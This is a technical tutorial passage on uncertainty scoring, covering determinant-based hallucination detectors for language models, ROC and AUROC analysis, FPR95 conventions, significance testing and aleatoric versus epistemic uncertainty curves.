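| 90° | 1 | 0 |

The score rises by 14 between an exact repetition and a difference of one degree, which might be only a change of punctuation. It rises by only another 8 between that point and completely unrelated answers. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the first increase would be 0.14, so the choice of $\varepsilon$ largely determines how much trivial rewording affects the score.

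The Gram matrix has one row per answer, while a covariance matrix has one row per predicted quantity. They are closely related because $V^\top V$ and $VV^\top$ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The main difference is that the Gram matrix measures vectors from the origin, not from their average. Two different answers therefore give a nonzero determinant, whereas the epistemic matrix of a two-member ensemble is always singular.

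In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes*, Hoche, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) consider an ideal encoder, which gives two answers a similarity of 1 if they have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. Each nonzero eigenvalue is then the number of answers that share one meaning. For example, twenty answers split evenly between two meanings give two eigenvalues of 10 and eighteen of 0.

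With $\varepsilon=10^{-10}$, each zero eigenvalue adds about $-23$ to the score, while the logarithm of a nonzero eigenvalue is at most 3. The determinant score therefore depends mostly on the number of distinct meanings and little on how evenly the answers are divided among them. If 20 answers split evenly between two meanings, the score is about $-410$. If 17 answers agree and the other three each have a different meaning, the score is about $-366$, which indicates more uncertainty. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the group sizes, instead gives the even split the higher uncertainty, 0.69 compared with 0.59.

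Real encoders don't produce ideal similarities. Hoche and colleagues show that even if every similarity is within 0.05 of its ideal value, an eigenvalue for 20 answers can be off by almost 1, about as much as one extra answer with a new meaning would contribute. This is a worst case, but the determinant is especially sensitive to such errors because small eigenvalues affect it so strongly. Their method gives all the eigenvalues to a classifier trained on labelled examples, which can learn how much weight to give each one.

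### EigenScore and Semantic Volume

EigenScore is the determinant score in INSIDE, a detector that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. It embeds each answer using the language model's hidden states, the intermediate vectors the model computes while processing text. It also subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates from that vector, and divides the log-determinant by the number of answers. Computing EigenScore this way requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide. Hoche and colleagues also point out that hidden states aren't trained to represent the meaning of a complete answer.

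Semantic Volume (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) needs only the text of the answers. It embeds them with a separate model and reduces each embedding from 1,536 numbers to 20. Li, Yu and colleagues tested it on answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. They labelled the model's main answer as a hallucination if it shared too little wording with the reference answer, and computed the score from 20 further answers drawn at random. Semantic Volume had an AUROC of 0.797 for separating 2,500 hallucinations from 2,500 correct answers, compared with 0.739 for semantic entropy and 0.655 for a score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens (words and word fragments).

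They also use Semantic Volume to find ambiguous questions, such as "Who played Spiderman?", which has a different answer for each film. They have another language model rephrase each question 20 times, then embed the rephrasings instead of the answers. They reduce each embedding to 10 numbers, so at least 10 of the 20 eigenvalues are zero for every question before the constant is added. These 10 eigenvalues shift every question's score by the same amount, so they don't change the ranking.

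The results for ambiguous questions are much weaker. On 3,000 questions, half of them ambiguous, Semantic Volume classified 58.0% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of ambiguous questions found, was 69.1%. This was the highest F1 score in the comparison, but calling every question ambiguous would give 66.7%.

Li and colleagues also argue that Semantic Volume generalises semantic entropy, because the log-determinant matches the entropy of Gaussian-distributed embeddings. When answers fall into separate groups, their embeddings are not Gaussian, and the two scores can disagree, as in the 17-against-3 example.

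### Why a repeated mistake gets a low score

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" all 20 times when asked for the capital of Australia. The embeddings are identical, so the Gram matrix has one eigenvalue of 20 and nineteen zeros, which gives the lowest possible Semantic Volume. Twenty repetitions of the correct answer, "Canberra", would give the same score. No threshold can separate these cases, because the score measures agreement between answers, not their accuracy.

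Consistent mistakes also limit the AUROC. If every correct answer were unanimous and 30% of the wrong ones were too, those wrong answers would tie with the correct ones, and the AUROC would be only 0.85 even if the score perfectly separated the other wrong answers from the correct ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They say their method does not cover confidently wrong answers and suggest fact-checking for them.

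A model can also get a high score when all its answers are correct, for example by naming 20 different rivers when asked for a river in France. The spread of a single model's answers is closest to what is called total uncertainty for covariance matrices, so a high score is weak evidence that a question is out of distribution. The Spiderman question would be ambiguous even if the training data contained many similar questions. A model may also give the same invented answer to an unfamiliar question every time, which would produce a low score.

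### Scores from a single answer

Some detectors compute a determinant from the hidden states of a single answer. The hidden score, which Sriramanan and colleagues introduced in 2024, builds its Gram matrix from one vector per token and divides the log-determinant by the number of tokens. The score measures how much the vectors vary within one answer, so it does not show whether the model would answer differently if asked again.

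In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025) tested the hidden score and two related scores. Matrix entropy is the entropy of the same Gram matrix's eigenvalues, each divided by their sum. The attention score is the average log-determinant of the network's attention matrices, whose weights control how much each token draws on itself and on earlier tokens. Because these matrices are triangular, the score depends only on how much each token attends to itself.

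They wrote correct answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and the number of times a word occurs in a list. They then damaged the answers in controlled ways and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as input. The table shows the AUROC for the most severe version of each kind of damage. The last five rows pool the three subjects.

| Damage | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
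|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, multiplication | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Wrong number, history | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Wrong number, counting | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedging, such as "probably" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to another question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repetition with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

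Yeats and colleagues conclude that different scores respond to different kinds of hallucination. Length is a simpler explanation that also fits the last two rows. Repetition makes an answer longer and truncation makes it shorter, and each score moves in opposite directions in the two cases. Matrix entropy has a higher maximum when there are more tokens, and a token late in a long text has more earlier tokens to attend to, which leaves less attention for itself. Comparing damaged answers with correct ones of the same length would test this.

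The pooled result for wrong numbers is poor because typical scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. One correction is to change the number in each answer by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction and measure how far the original's score lies from the average score of the altered versions. For the mildest errors, this raised the hidden score's AUROC on the pooled data from 0.56 to 0.96. It is less clear how to alter an answer that is a name or a paragraph.

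These figures are probably optimistic, because each AUROC in the table comes from whichever of the network's 32 layers performed best on the same data. The experiment also shows only how the model's hidden states respond when it reads mistakes in answers it did not write, and they may respond differently when it makes its own.

### Seventeen methods, ten models

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison that includes EigenScore. It covers 17 methods, ten language models and eight sets of up to 500 questions each. Another language model judged whether each main answer was correct. Methods that compare answers, including EigenScore, used ten additional answers per question.

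EigenScore came out in the middle. On the six models with publicly available weights, its average rank was about 7.3 among the 13 methods with tabulated results, and its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. The averages over the eight question sets for two of the ten models are typical of the closeness of the field:

| Method | Extra answers | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 10 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
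| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Kernel language entropy | 10 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | 0 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | 0 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Kernel language entropy replaces the groups in semantic entropy with degrees of similarity. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were on average under the model that generated it. The Calibrated Entropy Score is Villani and colleagues' own method and combines the average and the highest uncertainty over the next token. Over all 80 combinations of model and question set, it was not significantly better than EigenScore. But it and perplexity use only the main answer, so EigenScore's ten extra answers seem to have helped very little.

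This comparison computed EigenScore from the embeddings of a small separate encoder rather than from hidden states, so it tests the idea behind Semantic Volume more closely than it tests INSIDE. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a test case the two papers share, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.741 and semantic entropy 0.675. This gap of about 0.07 is close to the 0.06 by which Semantic Volume beat semantic entropy, so the comparison reproduces the determinant's advantage over semantic entropy in this case.

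EigenScore does not consistently outperform token probabilities. In one study, perplexity scored 0.748, slightly above EigenScore, whereas Li and colleagues reported only 0.655 for their score based on token probabilities, possibly because they describe summing the log-probabilities without dividing by the number of tokens, which would make long answers look uncertain. The two studies also chose and labelled their answers differently, so the formula may not explain the whole gap.

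### PARALLAX and the wording of answers

A detector can score well on a benchmark without detecting uncertainty if the false answers are worded differently from the true ones. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) checked for this with a baseline that compares only the words of the false and reference answers and uses nothing from the language model. On HaluEval, a popular benchmark, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.98. They treat a detector's result as suspect if it is within 0.05 of this baseline.

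In four of their six benchmarks, the prompt includes the answer under test. One of their own detectors, a classifier trained on hidden states, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in this format but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The prompt does not include the answer in the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench. Trained classifiers reached 0.91 on HaluBench, although the wording baseline also reached 0.77.

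INSIDE did badly on every benchmark. On Llama-3.3-70B, the only model it was tested on, its AUROC was 0.59 on TruthfulQA (a set of questions about common misconceptions), 0.55 on legal questions and 0.50, which is chance level, on the other four benchmarks. It therefore did not benefit from differences in wording, but it also detected almost nothing.

Proponents of determinant scores could question whether this was a fair test. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and the benchmark pairs each with one true and one false answer. A score computed from a model's repeated answers to a question is the same whichever of the two is being tested, so it cannot separate true answers from false ones. This objection applies only if the researchers gave the model only the question when sampling answers, and their description does not make clear whether they did.

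The sampling method is also unclear. The main text describes ten random answers per question, but the technical appendix reports that every answer was generated by always picking the most probable token. In that case, all ten answers would be identical, EigenScore would depend only on the length of a single vector, and an AUROC near 0.5 would be unsurprising.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu provide evidence on consistent mistakes. They trained a classifier on how much the hidden states varied across ten answers, and its AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.27, so false answers tended to get lower scores than true ones. They attribute this to models confidently repeating popular myths. That explanation fits the Sydney example, but a classifier trained on labelled answers should have learned to reverse its scores, so something else may have gone wrong. The same classifier scored 0.78 on RAGTruth, although the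 paper's text reports AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method on that dataset.

Neither comparison tested Semantic Volume, and neither tested EigenScore on hidden states with clearly random answers and labels for the model's own mistakes. Proponents can fairly regard the question as open, but they would still need to show that using ten or twenty extra answers detects more mistakes than perplexity, which requires none. The case for a determinant score is strongest when a model returns only text, because perplexity is then unavailable and Semantic Volume still works.

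## Building and reading a ROC curve for an uncertainty score

To build a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for an uncertainty score, we test the score on inputs already labelled in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD). The name comes from signal detection theory, where the task was to decide whether a noisy reading contained a signal.

### From ten scores to a curve

Suppose a model gives ten test inputs these log-determinants:

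- In-distribution: −6, −5, −4.5, −3, −1
- OOD: −4, −2, −1.5, 0, 2

A threshold of −3.5 flags the in-distribution inputs at −3 and −1 and every OOD input except the one at −4. The true positive rate, the share of OOD inputs flagged, is 80%. The false positive rate, the share of in-distribution inputs flagged, is 40%. These rates give the point (0.4, 0.8) on the ROC curve, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis.

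The other points come from moving the threshold. A threshold above 2 flags nothing, so the curve starts in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold past an OOD score moves the curve up by 0.2, and lowering it past an in-distribution score moves the curve right by 0.2.

| Threshold | In-distribution flagged | OOD flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Between 0 and 2 | 0% | 20% |
| Between −1 and 0 | 0% | 40% |
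| Between −1.5 and −1 | 20% | 40% |
| Between −2 and −1.5 | 20% | 60% |
| Between −3 and −2 | 20% | 80% |
| Between −4 and −3 | 40% | 80% |
| Between −4.5 and −4 | 40% | 100% |
| Between −5 and −4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Between −6 and −5 | 80% | 100% |
| Below −6 | 100% | 100% |

On these ten inputs, −3.5 is a poor threshold. A threshold of −2.5 catches the same four OOD inputs with half the false alarms, and −4.25 catches all five with the same number of false alarms as −3.5.

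### The area as a count of pairs

The area under the curve, or AUROC, is 0.84. It consists of five columns, each 0.2 wide, with heights 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Five OOD and five in-distribution inputs make 25 pairs. The OOD input at −4 scores above three in-distribution inputs, those at −2 and −1.5 score above four each, and those at 0 and 2 score above all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, and 21/25 is 0.84. In general, as Paplhám and colleagues write it,

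$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_{\text{ood}}>s_{\text{id}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\text{ood}}=s_{\text{id}}).$$

If the OOD input at −4 had scored −4.5, it would have tied with one in-distribution input, and the AUROC would have been 20.5/25, or 0.82. When an ensemble is so small that its matrices are all singular, every epistemic determinant is zero, so all the pairs tie and the AUROC is 0.5, however much the members disagree.

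The AUROC is a rescaled version of the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney statistic, which statisticians use to test whether two samples come from the same distribution (Flach, 2016, *ROC Analysis*). For ten inputs, the test is easy to do by hand. There are 252 ways to interleave five OOD scores with five in-distribution scores, and 12 of them give an AUROC of 0.84 or more. If the score carries no information, all 252 are equally likely, so it would do this well about 5% of the time. Ten inputs are therefore far too few for a serious trial.

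### Only the ranking counts

Scoring the inputs by determinant instead of log-determinant does not change their ranking, so the ROC curve stays the same. The determinants run from $e^{-6}\approx0.0025$ to $e^{2}\approx7.39$. The OOD input has the higher score in the same 21 pairs, and the threshold of −3.5 becomes $e^{-3.5}\approx0.03$, which flags the same six inputs.

Comparing averages does not show how many pairs the score ranks correctly. The mean determinant of the OOD inputs is about 20 times that of the in-distribution inputs, but most of that difference comes from the single input with determinant 7.39. The mean log-determinant is −1.1 for the OOD inputs and −3.9 for the in-distribution inputs.

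An AUROC below 0.5 means that in-distribution inputs usually score higher than OOD ones. If the score measures uncertainty, the model is typically more certain about the OOD inputs. Flipping the sign of the score turns an AUROC of 0.16 into 0.84, but an evaluator who does this after seeing the results has used the OOD test set to design the detector. The flipped score flags inputs on which the model is unusually certain, and a different OOD set may well need the opposite sign. In a small trial, the AUROC can also fall below 0.5 by chance.

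An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't always mean the score is uninformative. Flach gives the example of a classifier that ranks half of one class above all of the other class and half below it. This could happen if an OOD set mixed cluttered scenes, which get very large determinants, with blank images, which get very small ones. A detector that flagged both extremes would work perfectly on that set. Histograms of each group's scores would show the pattern.

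### The false positive rate at 95%

Many papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Unfortunately the name covers two different quantities, because researchers disagree about which group counts as positive. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, tell them apart with subscripts:

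- FPR95 with OOD inputs as positives is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the OOD inputs.
- FPR95 with in-distribution inputs as positives is the share of OOD inputs missed when the threshold is high enough to accept 95% of the in-distribution inputs.

With only five inputs in each group, a 95% true-positive rate requires all five positives to be identified correctly. If OOD inputs are the positives, the threshold in the example must be below −4 to flag them all. It then also flags two in-distribution inputs, so the false-positive rate is 0.4. If in-distribution inputs are the positives, the threshold must be −1 or higher to accept them all. It then misses the OOD inputs at −4, −2 and −1.5, so the false-positive rate is 0.6. The AUROC is 0.84 under either convention, provided the sign of the score changes along with the labels.

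Both conventions remain in use. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the ODIN detector, treats in-distribution images as positives, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) and *What Information Matters?* (2026) treat OOD inputs as positives. Becktor and colleagues found papers that cite one another but use different conventions without saying so. Readers therefore have to check how each paper defines FPR95 before comparing values.

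The version with in-distribution inputs as positives seems more useful to someone running a detector, because it fixes the false alarm rate at 5% and measures the share of OOD inputs the detector misses. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025), which proposes a cross-validation procedure for OOD detectors, reports the complement, the share of OOD inputs caught at a 5% false positive rate.

### Crossing curves

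Two scores can have the same AUROC but very different curves. Suppose a second score ranks four OOD inputs above everything else and the fifth above only one in-distribution input. It orders 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 pairs correctly, the same number as the first score.

| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| OOD inputs caught with no false alarms | 40% | 80% |
| FPR95, OOD as positives | 0.4 | 0.8 |
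| FPR95, in-distribution as positives | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The curves cross. The second score is better for a user who can tolerate few false alarms, and the first is better for a user who must catch every OOD input. The two versions of FPR95 rank the scores in opposite orders because they measure opposite ends of the curve.

Such crossings also occur in benchmarks. *OOD-RL-Bench* injects nine kinds of anomaly into the experience of reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn by trial and error) and compares detectors on each. For eight of the nine, the detector with the best AUROC also had the best FPR95. For the ninth, a detector based on time-series features had a better FPR95 than the PEDM detector but a worse AUROC. Their curves must cross, because one detector is better overall and the other is better at the 95% point. The full curves are therefore worth printing when a choice between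 detectors depends on them.

### When OOD inputs are rare

The ROC curve uses separate flagging rates for OOD and in-distribution inputs, so it does not depend on how common OOD inputs are. Becktor and colleagues call this desirable, while *What Information Matters?* warns that the AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. Both are right, because the AUROC stays the same as OOD inputs become rarer, but a smaller share of the alarms at any given threshold are correct.

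Say that 1% of inputs are OOD, and a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. This share is the detector's precision, and if $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

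With equal numbers of OOD and in-distribution inputs, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, it would need a false positive rate just under 1% for half its alarms to be correct. Measuring a rate that low requires many in-distribution test inputs, because 1,000 of them would produce only about ten false alarms.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for the true positive rate. For the ten scores above, the first two OOD inputs are flagged before any in-distribution input, so precision is 100% at 40% recall. At 80% recall, one of the five flagged inputs is in-distribution, so precision is 80%. At full recall, precision is 5/7, or about 71%. If only 1% of inputs were OOD and the ROC curve stayed the same, precision at 80% recall would drop to about 4%.

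The area under this curve, AUPR, is often reported with the AUROC. A score that ranks inputs at random has an AUPR of about $\pi$, so an AUPR of 0.5 is no better than chance in a balanced trial but far better than chance when 1% of inputs are OOD. AUPR also depends on which group counts as positive, which is why the ODIN paper reports two versions. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* recommends AUPR for settings where OOD inputs are rare, but this helps only if OOD inputs are about as rare in the trial as in use. Many benchmarks contain thousands of OOD images, and for those it is better to read the two rates off the ROC curve and put a realistic $\pi$ into the formula.

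The best threshold also depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Flach shows that the best operating point depends on the ratio of the two groups' sizes multiplied by the ratio of the losses from the two mistakes. In the ten-score example with 1% OOD inputs, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is about −0.5 if a missed OOD input is less than 49.5 times as bad as a false alarm, −2.5 if it is between 49.5 and 99 times as bad, and −4.25 if it is more than 99 times as bad. A threshold of −3.5 never gives the lowest expected loss.

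### Comparing two curves

Suppose one score has an AUROC of 0.84 on a test set and another has 0.86. The gap could come from the particular inputs in the test set or from the particular networks that produced the scores, and these two sources of error require different checks.

For the first, the comparison should be paired, with both scores computed on the same inputs. An unusually hard test set lowers both AUROCs, and much of this error cancels in the difference. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.01 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.0045, and the gap of 0.02 is more than four times as large. Treating the two results as independent would give a standard error of 0.014, and the gap would look like noise. Scores for epistemic and total uncertainty from one model usually have strongly correlated errors, because the total matrix includes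 the epistemic one.

The paired bootstrap estimates the sampling error in the difference between two scores' AUROCs. An evaluator draws a new set of the same size from the OOD inputs, with replacement, and does the same with the in-distribution inputs. Each input keeps both of its scores. The evaluator computes both AUROCs on the new sets, records the difference, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is an approximate 95% confidence interval. If it excludes zero, the choice of inputs is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The method also works for FPR95 and precision. The main pitfall is treating related inputs as independent. Frames from one video are nearly identical, for example, so an evaluator should resample whole videos.

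DeLong's test, which Elizabeth DeLong and two colleagues published in 1988, calculates the error of an AUROC without random draws. For each OOD input it takes the share of in-distribution inputs with lower scores, which in the example gives 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. For each in-distribution input it takes the share of OOD inputs with higher scores, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.4. Both lists average 0.84, and their variances are 0.028 and 0.068. Dividing each variance by the number of inputs in its group and adding the results gives

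$$\frac{0.028}{5}+\frac{0.068}{5}=0.0192,$$

so the standard error is about 0.14. To compare two scores, the test applies the same formula to the difference between each input's two shares, then divides the gap in AUROC by the resulting standard error. It assumes that this ratio roughly follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for large test sets. For ten inputs it is not, since the usual 95% interval around 0.84 would run from 0.57 to 1.11.

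Neither method accounts for variation in training, because both treat the trained networks as fixed. Training the same network again from different random starting weights would give different scores. The remedy is to train several times and compare the scores within each run. If five runs gave differences of 0.03, 0.01, 0.02, −0.01 and 0.02, the mean would be 0.014 with a standard error of 0.007. This mean is only 2.1 standard errors from zero, and with five runs the usual $t$-test requires about 2.8 for significance. With a large enough test set, DeLong's test could still give a significant result in every run, including the one where the difference is negative.

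The effect of the training run varies between data sets. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they identified regret, then repeated the ranking with new random seeds. On CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with about fifty human labels each, the rankings from two seeds had a correlation of 0.93. On QualityMRI, a set of medical scans, the correlation was 0.02, so the order of the methods was almost entirely due to chance. These figures concern regret, but they are a good reason to distrust OOD results from a single run.

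### Setting the threshold

The OOD inputs a detector will face are usually unknown, so the standard way to choose its threshold is to hold back some in-distribution inputs from training and find the value that flags an acceptable share of them, say 5%. Using training inputs instead would put the threshold too low, because their uncertainty scores tend to be lower than those of new in-distribution inputs.

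The number of validation inputs also matters. In the example, a threshold of −1 flags none of the five in-distribution inputs. But a sixth input from the same source would have a one in six chance of scoring highest, so the expected false alarm rate is about 17%. A threshold that flags no validation inputs needs at least 19 of them to bring the expected rate down to 5%. With 1,000 inputs and a threshold that flags 50 of them, the true rate will usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

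Choosing the threshold on the OOD test set makes a detector look better than it is. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object that benchmarks often let the threshold change from one OOD set to the next. FPR95 does this by definition when OOD inputs are the positives, because the threshold is set from the OOD scores. Humblot-Renaux et al. tested the detectors ODIN and SNGP on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using a single threshold for each detector, set to flag 5% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

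| OOD set | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.974 | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% | 0.991 | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 50.9% | 0.991 | 5.0% |

At this threshold, ODIN missed half of the house numbers, even though its AUROC of 0.90 on them would look good in many papers. A threshold tailored to the house numbers would have missed only 18.5% of them while flagging 18.5% of the familiar images, but choosing it would have required seeing the house numbers first. Which detector is better also depends on the OOD set, and a significance test on a single set can't show that.

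Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also accept a threshold tuned on a separate OOD set that the final test doesn't include. They used CIFAR-100, whose images resemble those in CIFAR-10, and chose the threshold where the two error rates were equal. ODIN then missed only 17% of the house numbers but flagged 19.6% of the familiar images. A near OOD set tends to lower the threshold, so the method suits users who expect near OOD inputs and can tolerate the false alarms.

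They also argue that a good detector should leave a wide gap between the two groups' scores, so that a slightly wrong threshold does little harm. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 1 even if one has a wide gap and the other almost none. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores between 0 and 1. It plots the false positive rate and the share of missed OOD inputs against the threshold, and averages the areas under the two curves. The two areas equal the mean in-distribution score and one minus the mean OOD score, so the AUTC depends only on the difference between the two means.

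AUTC is awkward for determinants because they have no natural scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling the ten log-determinants to fill that range gives an AUTC of 0.33, while rescaling the determinants themselves gives 0.39, which is worse, even though both flag the same inputs at matching thresholds. A more direct check is to move the threshold to the values that flag 3% and 7% of the validation inputs and see how much the share of missed OOD inputs changes.

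## Comparing ROC curves for aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

A model that produces aleatoric, epistemic and total covariance matrices for each prediction gives three scores per input, and so three ROC curves per test set. The epistemic curve is usually expected to be the highest, because epistemic uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar inputs while aleatoric uncertainty follows the noise. Whether that happens depends on how noisy the test inputs are, how the model estimates each type of uncertainty, and which OOD inputs the evaluator chose.

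### One model, three curves

The comparison has five steps:

1. Train the model once, and settle all its options without looking at the OOD test inputs.
2. Run every test input through the model, and store each ensemble member's mean and noise matrix.
3. Compute the aleatoric matrix $A$ and the epistemic matrix $E$ from the law of total covariance, and add them to get the total matrix $T$.
4. Take the log-determinant of each matrix.
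5. Plot a curve for each score, and compare the AUROCs with a paired bootstrap.

The three curves should differ only in the matrix used. If the aleatoric curve comes from a single network and the epistemic curve from an ensemble, a gap between them may be due to the networks rather than the type of uncertainty. With Monte Carlo dropout, all three matrices should come from the same forward passes. An aleatoric AUROC of 0.3 is a valid result, and means that the network tends to predict less noise for OOD inputs than for familiar ones.

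An ensemble with no more members than the model has outputs makes the comparison unfair, because its epistemic determinants are all zero. If a larger ensemble is impractical, the evaluator can add the same small constant to the variances in all three matrices. Plotting the three curves for the trace also helps. If total uncertainty beats epistemic uncertainty on the determinant but not on the trace, this is probably because the noise has added variance in directions where the epistemic matrix had almost none.

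The experiments discussed here are relevant to choosing which kind of uncertainty to use, but they don't test determinants of matrices with several outputs. They use other scalar scores, such as the variance of a single output or the mutual information of a classifier.

### Noisy but familiar inputs

Suppose an ensemble predicts the ball's position in eight images. In each image, the noise variance is the same in both directions, the variance from disagreement between members is also the same in both directions, and there is no covariance. Each determinant is then the square of a variance. For example, the total determinant for the first blurred image is $(4+0.3)^2\approx18.5$.

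| Image | Noise variance | Disagreement variance | $\det A$ | $\det E$ | $\det T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, sharp | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.21 |
| Familiar, sharp | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.44 |
| Familiar, blurred | 4 | 0.3 | 16 | 0.09 | 18.5 |
| Familiar, blurred | 9 | 0.4 | 81 | 0.16 | 88.4 |
| Unfamiliar, sharp | 1 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.82 |
| Unfamiliar, sharp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
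| Unfamiliar, sharp | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Unfamiliar, sharp | 1 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 25 |

The epistemic determinant orders 15 of the 16 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.94. The total determinant orders only 9 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.56, because the two blurred images score higher than most of the unfamiliar ones. The aleatoric AUROC is 0.25. At the left end of the curves, the epistemic score flags three of the four unfamiliar images before its first false alarm, whereas the highest total score belongs to a familiar image.

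The total log-determinant splits into the aleatoric one and a term for the disagreement relative to the noise:

$$\log\det T=\log\det A+\log\det(I+A^{-1}E).$$

When the disagreement is small compared with the noise, the last term is close to zero and the total score nearly equals the aleatoric score. If every disagreement variance in the table were 100 times smaller, the epistemic curve would not change, but the total AUROC would fall to 0.50, because disagreement could only break ties between equally noisy images. An ensemble whose members disagree too little can therefore have a good epistemic curve and a poor total one.

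Total uncertainty can also separate familiar from unfamiliar images better than epistemic uncertainty does. If all the familiar images have a noise variance of 1 and all the unfamiliar ones have a variance of 4, the total AUROC rises to 1 while the epistemic AUROC stays at 0.94. If the noise variance is the same for every image, the aleatoric AUROC is 0.5 and, for a model with one output, the total and epistemic ROC curves are identical.

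The ratio $\det T/\det A$ is worth plotting as a fourth curve. It keeps only the last term of the equation, and it separates the eight images in the table perfectly. But it gives lower scores to unfamiliar inputs that are also noisy. In the version where the unfamiliar images have a noise variance of 4, its AUROC drops to 0.63.

### Curves from an evidential network

In evidential regression, $E=A/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the learned amount of evidence. With $n$ outputs, the other two scores follow from the aleatoric one:

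$$\log\det E=\log\det A-n\log\kappa,$$
$$\log\det T=\log\det A+n\log\left(1+\tfrac1\kappa\right).$$

If $\kappa$ has the same value for every input, the three curves coincide, so any gap between them comes from variation in $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is lower on every OOD input than on every in-distribution one, the epistemic score orders at least as many pairs correctly as the total score, which orders at least as many correctly as the aleatoric score. The total curve stays near the aleatoric curve when $\kappa$ is well above 1 and near the epistemic curve when $\kappa$ is close to zero.

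However, $\kappa$ can itself depend on the noise. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Risk View of Uncertainty*, attribute this to Amini and colleagues' penalty on evidence, which grows with the prediction error. Even a perfect prediction of the mean leaves an average absolute error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$, when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The penalty therefore reduces evidence most where the outcome is noisiest. A noisy but familiar input gets the low $\kappa$ and high epistemic score that an unfamiliar input should get.

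In Wizgall and colleagues' experiments, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates of an evidential model built from decision trees had a rank correlation of 1.00, so the model's three ROC curves would be almost indistinguishable.

### White wine and red wine

When a model has one output, the determinant of its covariance matrix is the variance. Such a model gives the simplest comparison, but it leaves out how the noise and the disagreement align across different output directions.

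Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines, each described by eleven chemical measurements such as acidity and sulphur dioxide, and used red wines as OOD inputs. They generated synthetic outcomes from known random functions and added noise whose level varied smoothly with the measurements, which let them calculate how uncertain an ideal learner would be. They tested 19 methods, two of which were variants of others, on 15 versions of the data, each with 1,500 held-out white wines and 1,500 red ones.

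Adding the aleatoric variance to the epistemic variance lowered the AUROC for most of the neural networks. The network with the best epistemic score used a Laplace approximation (a Gaussian distribution over the weights around their trained values), and its AUROC fell from 0.982 to 0.735. The AUROC of another network, whose Laplace approximation starts from a prior over functions, fell from 0.950 to 0.619.

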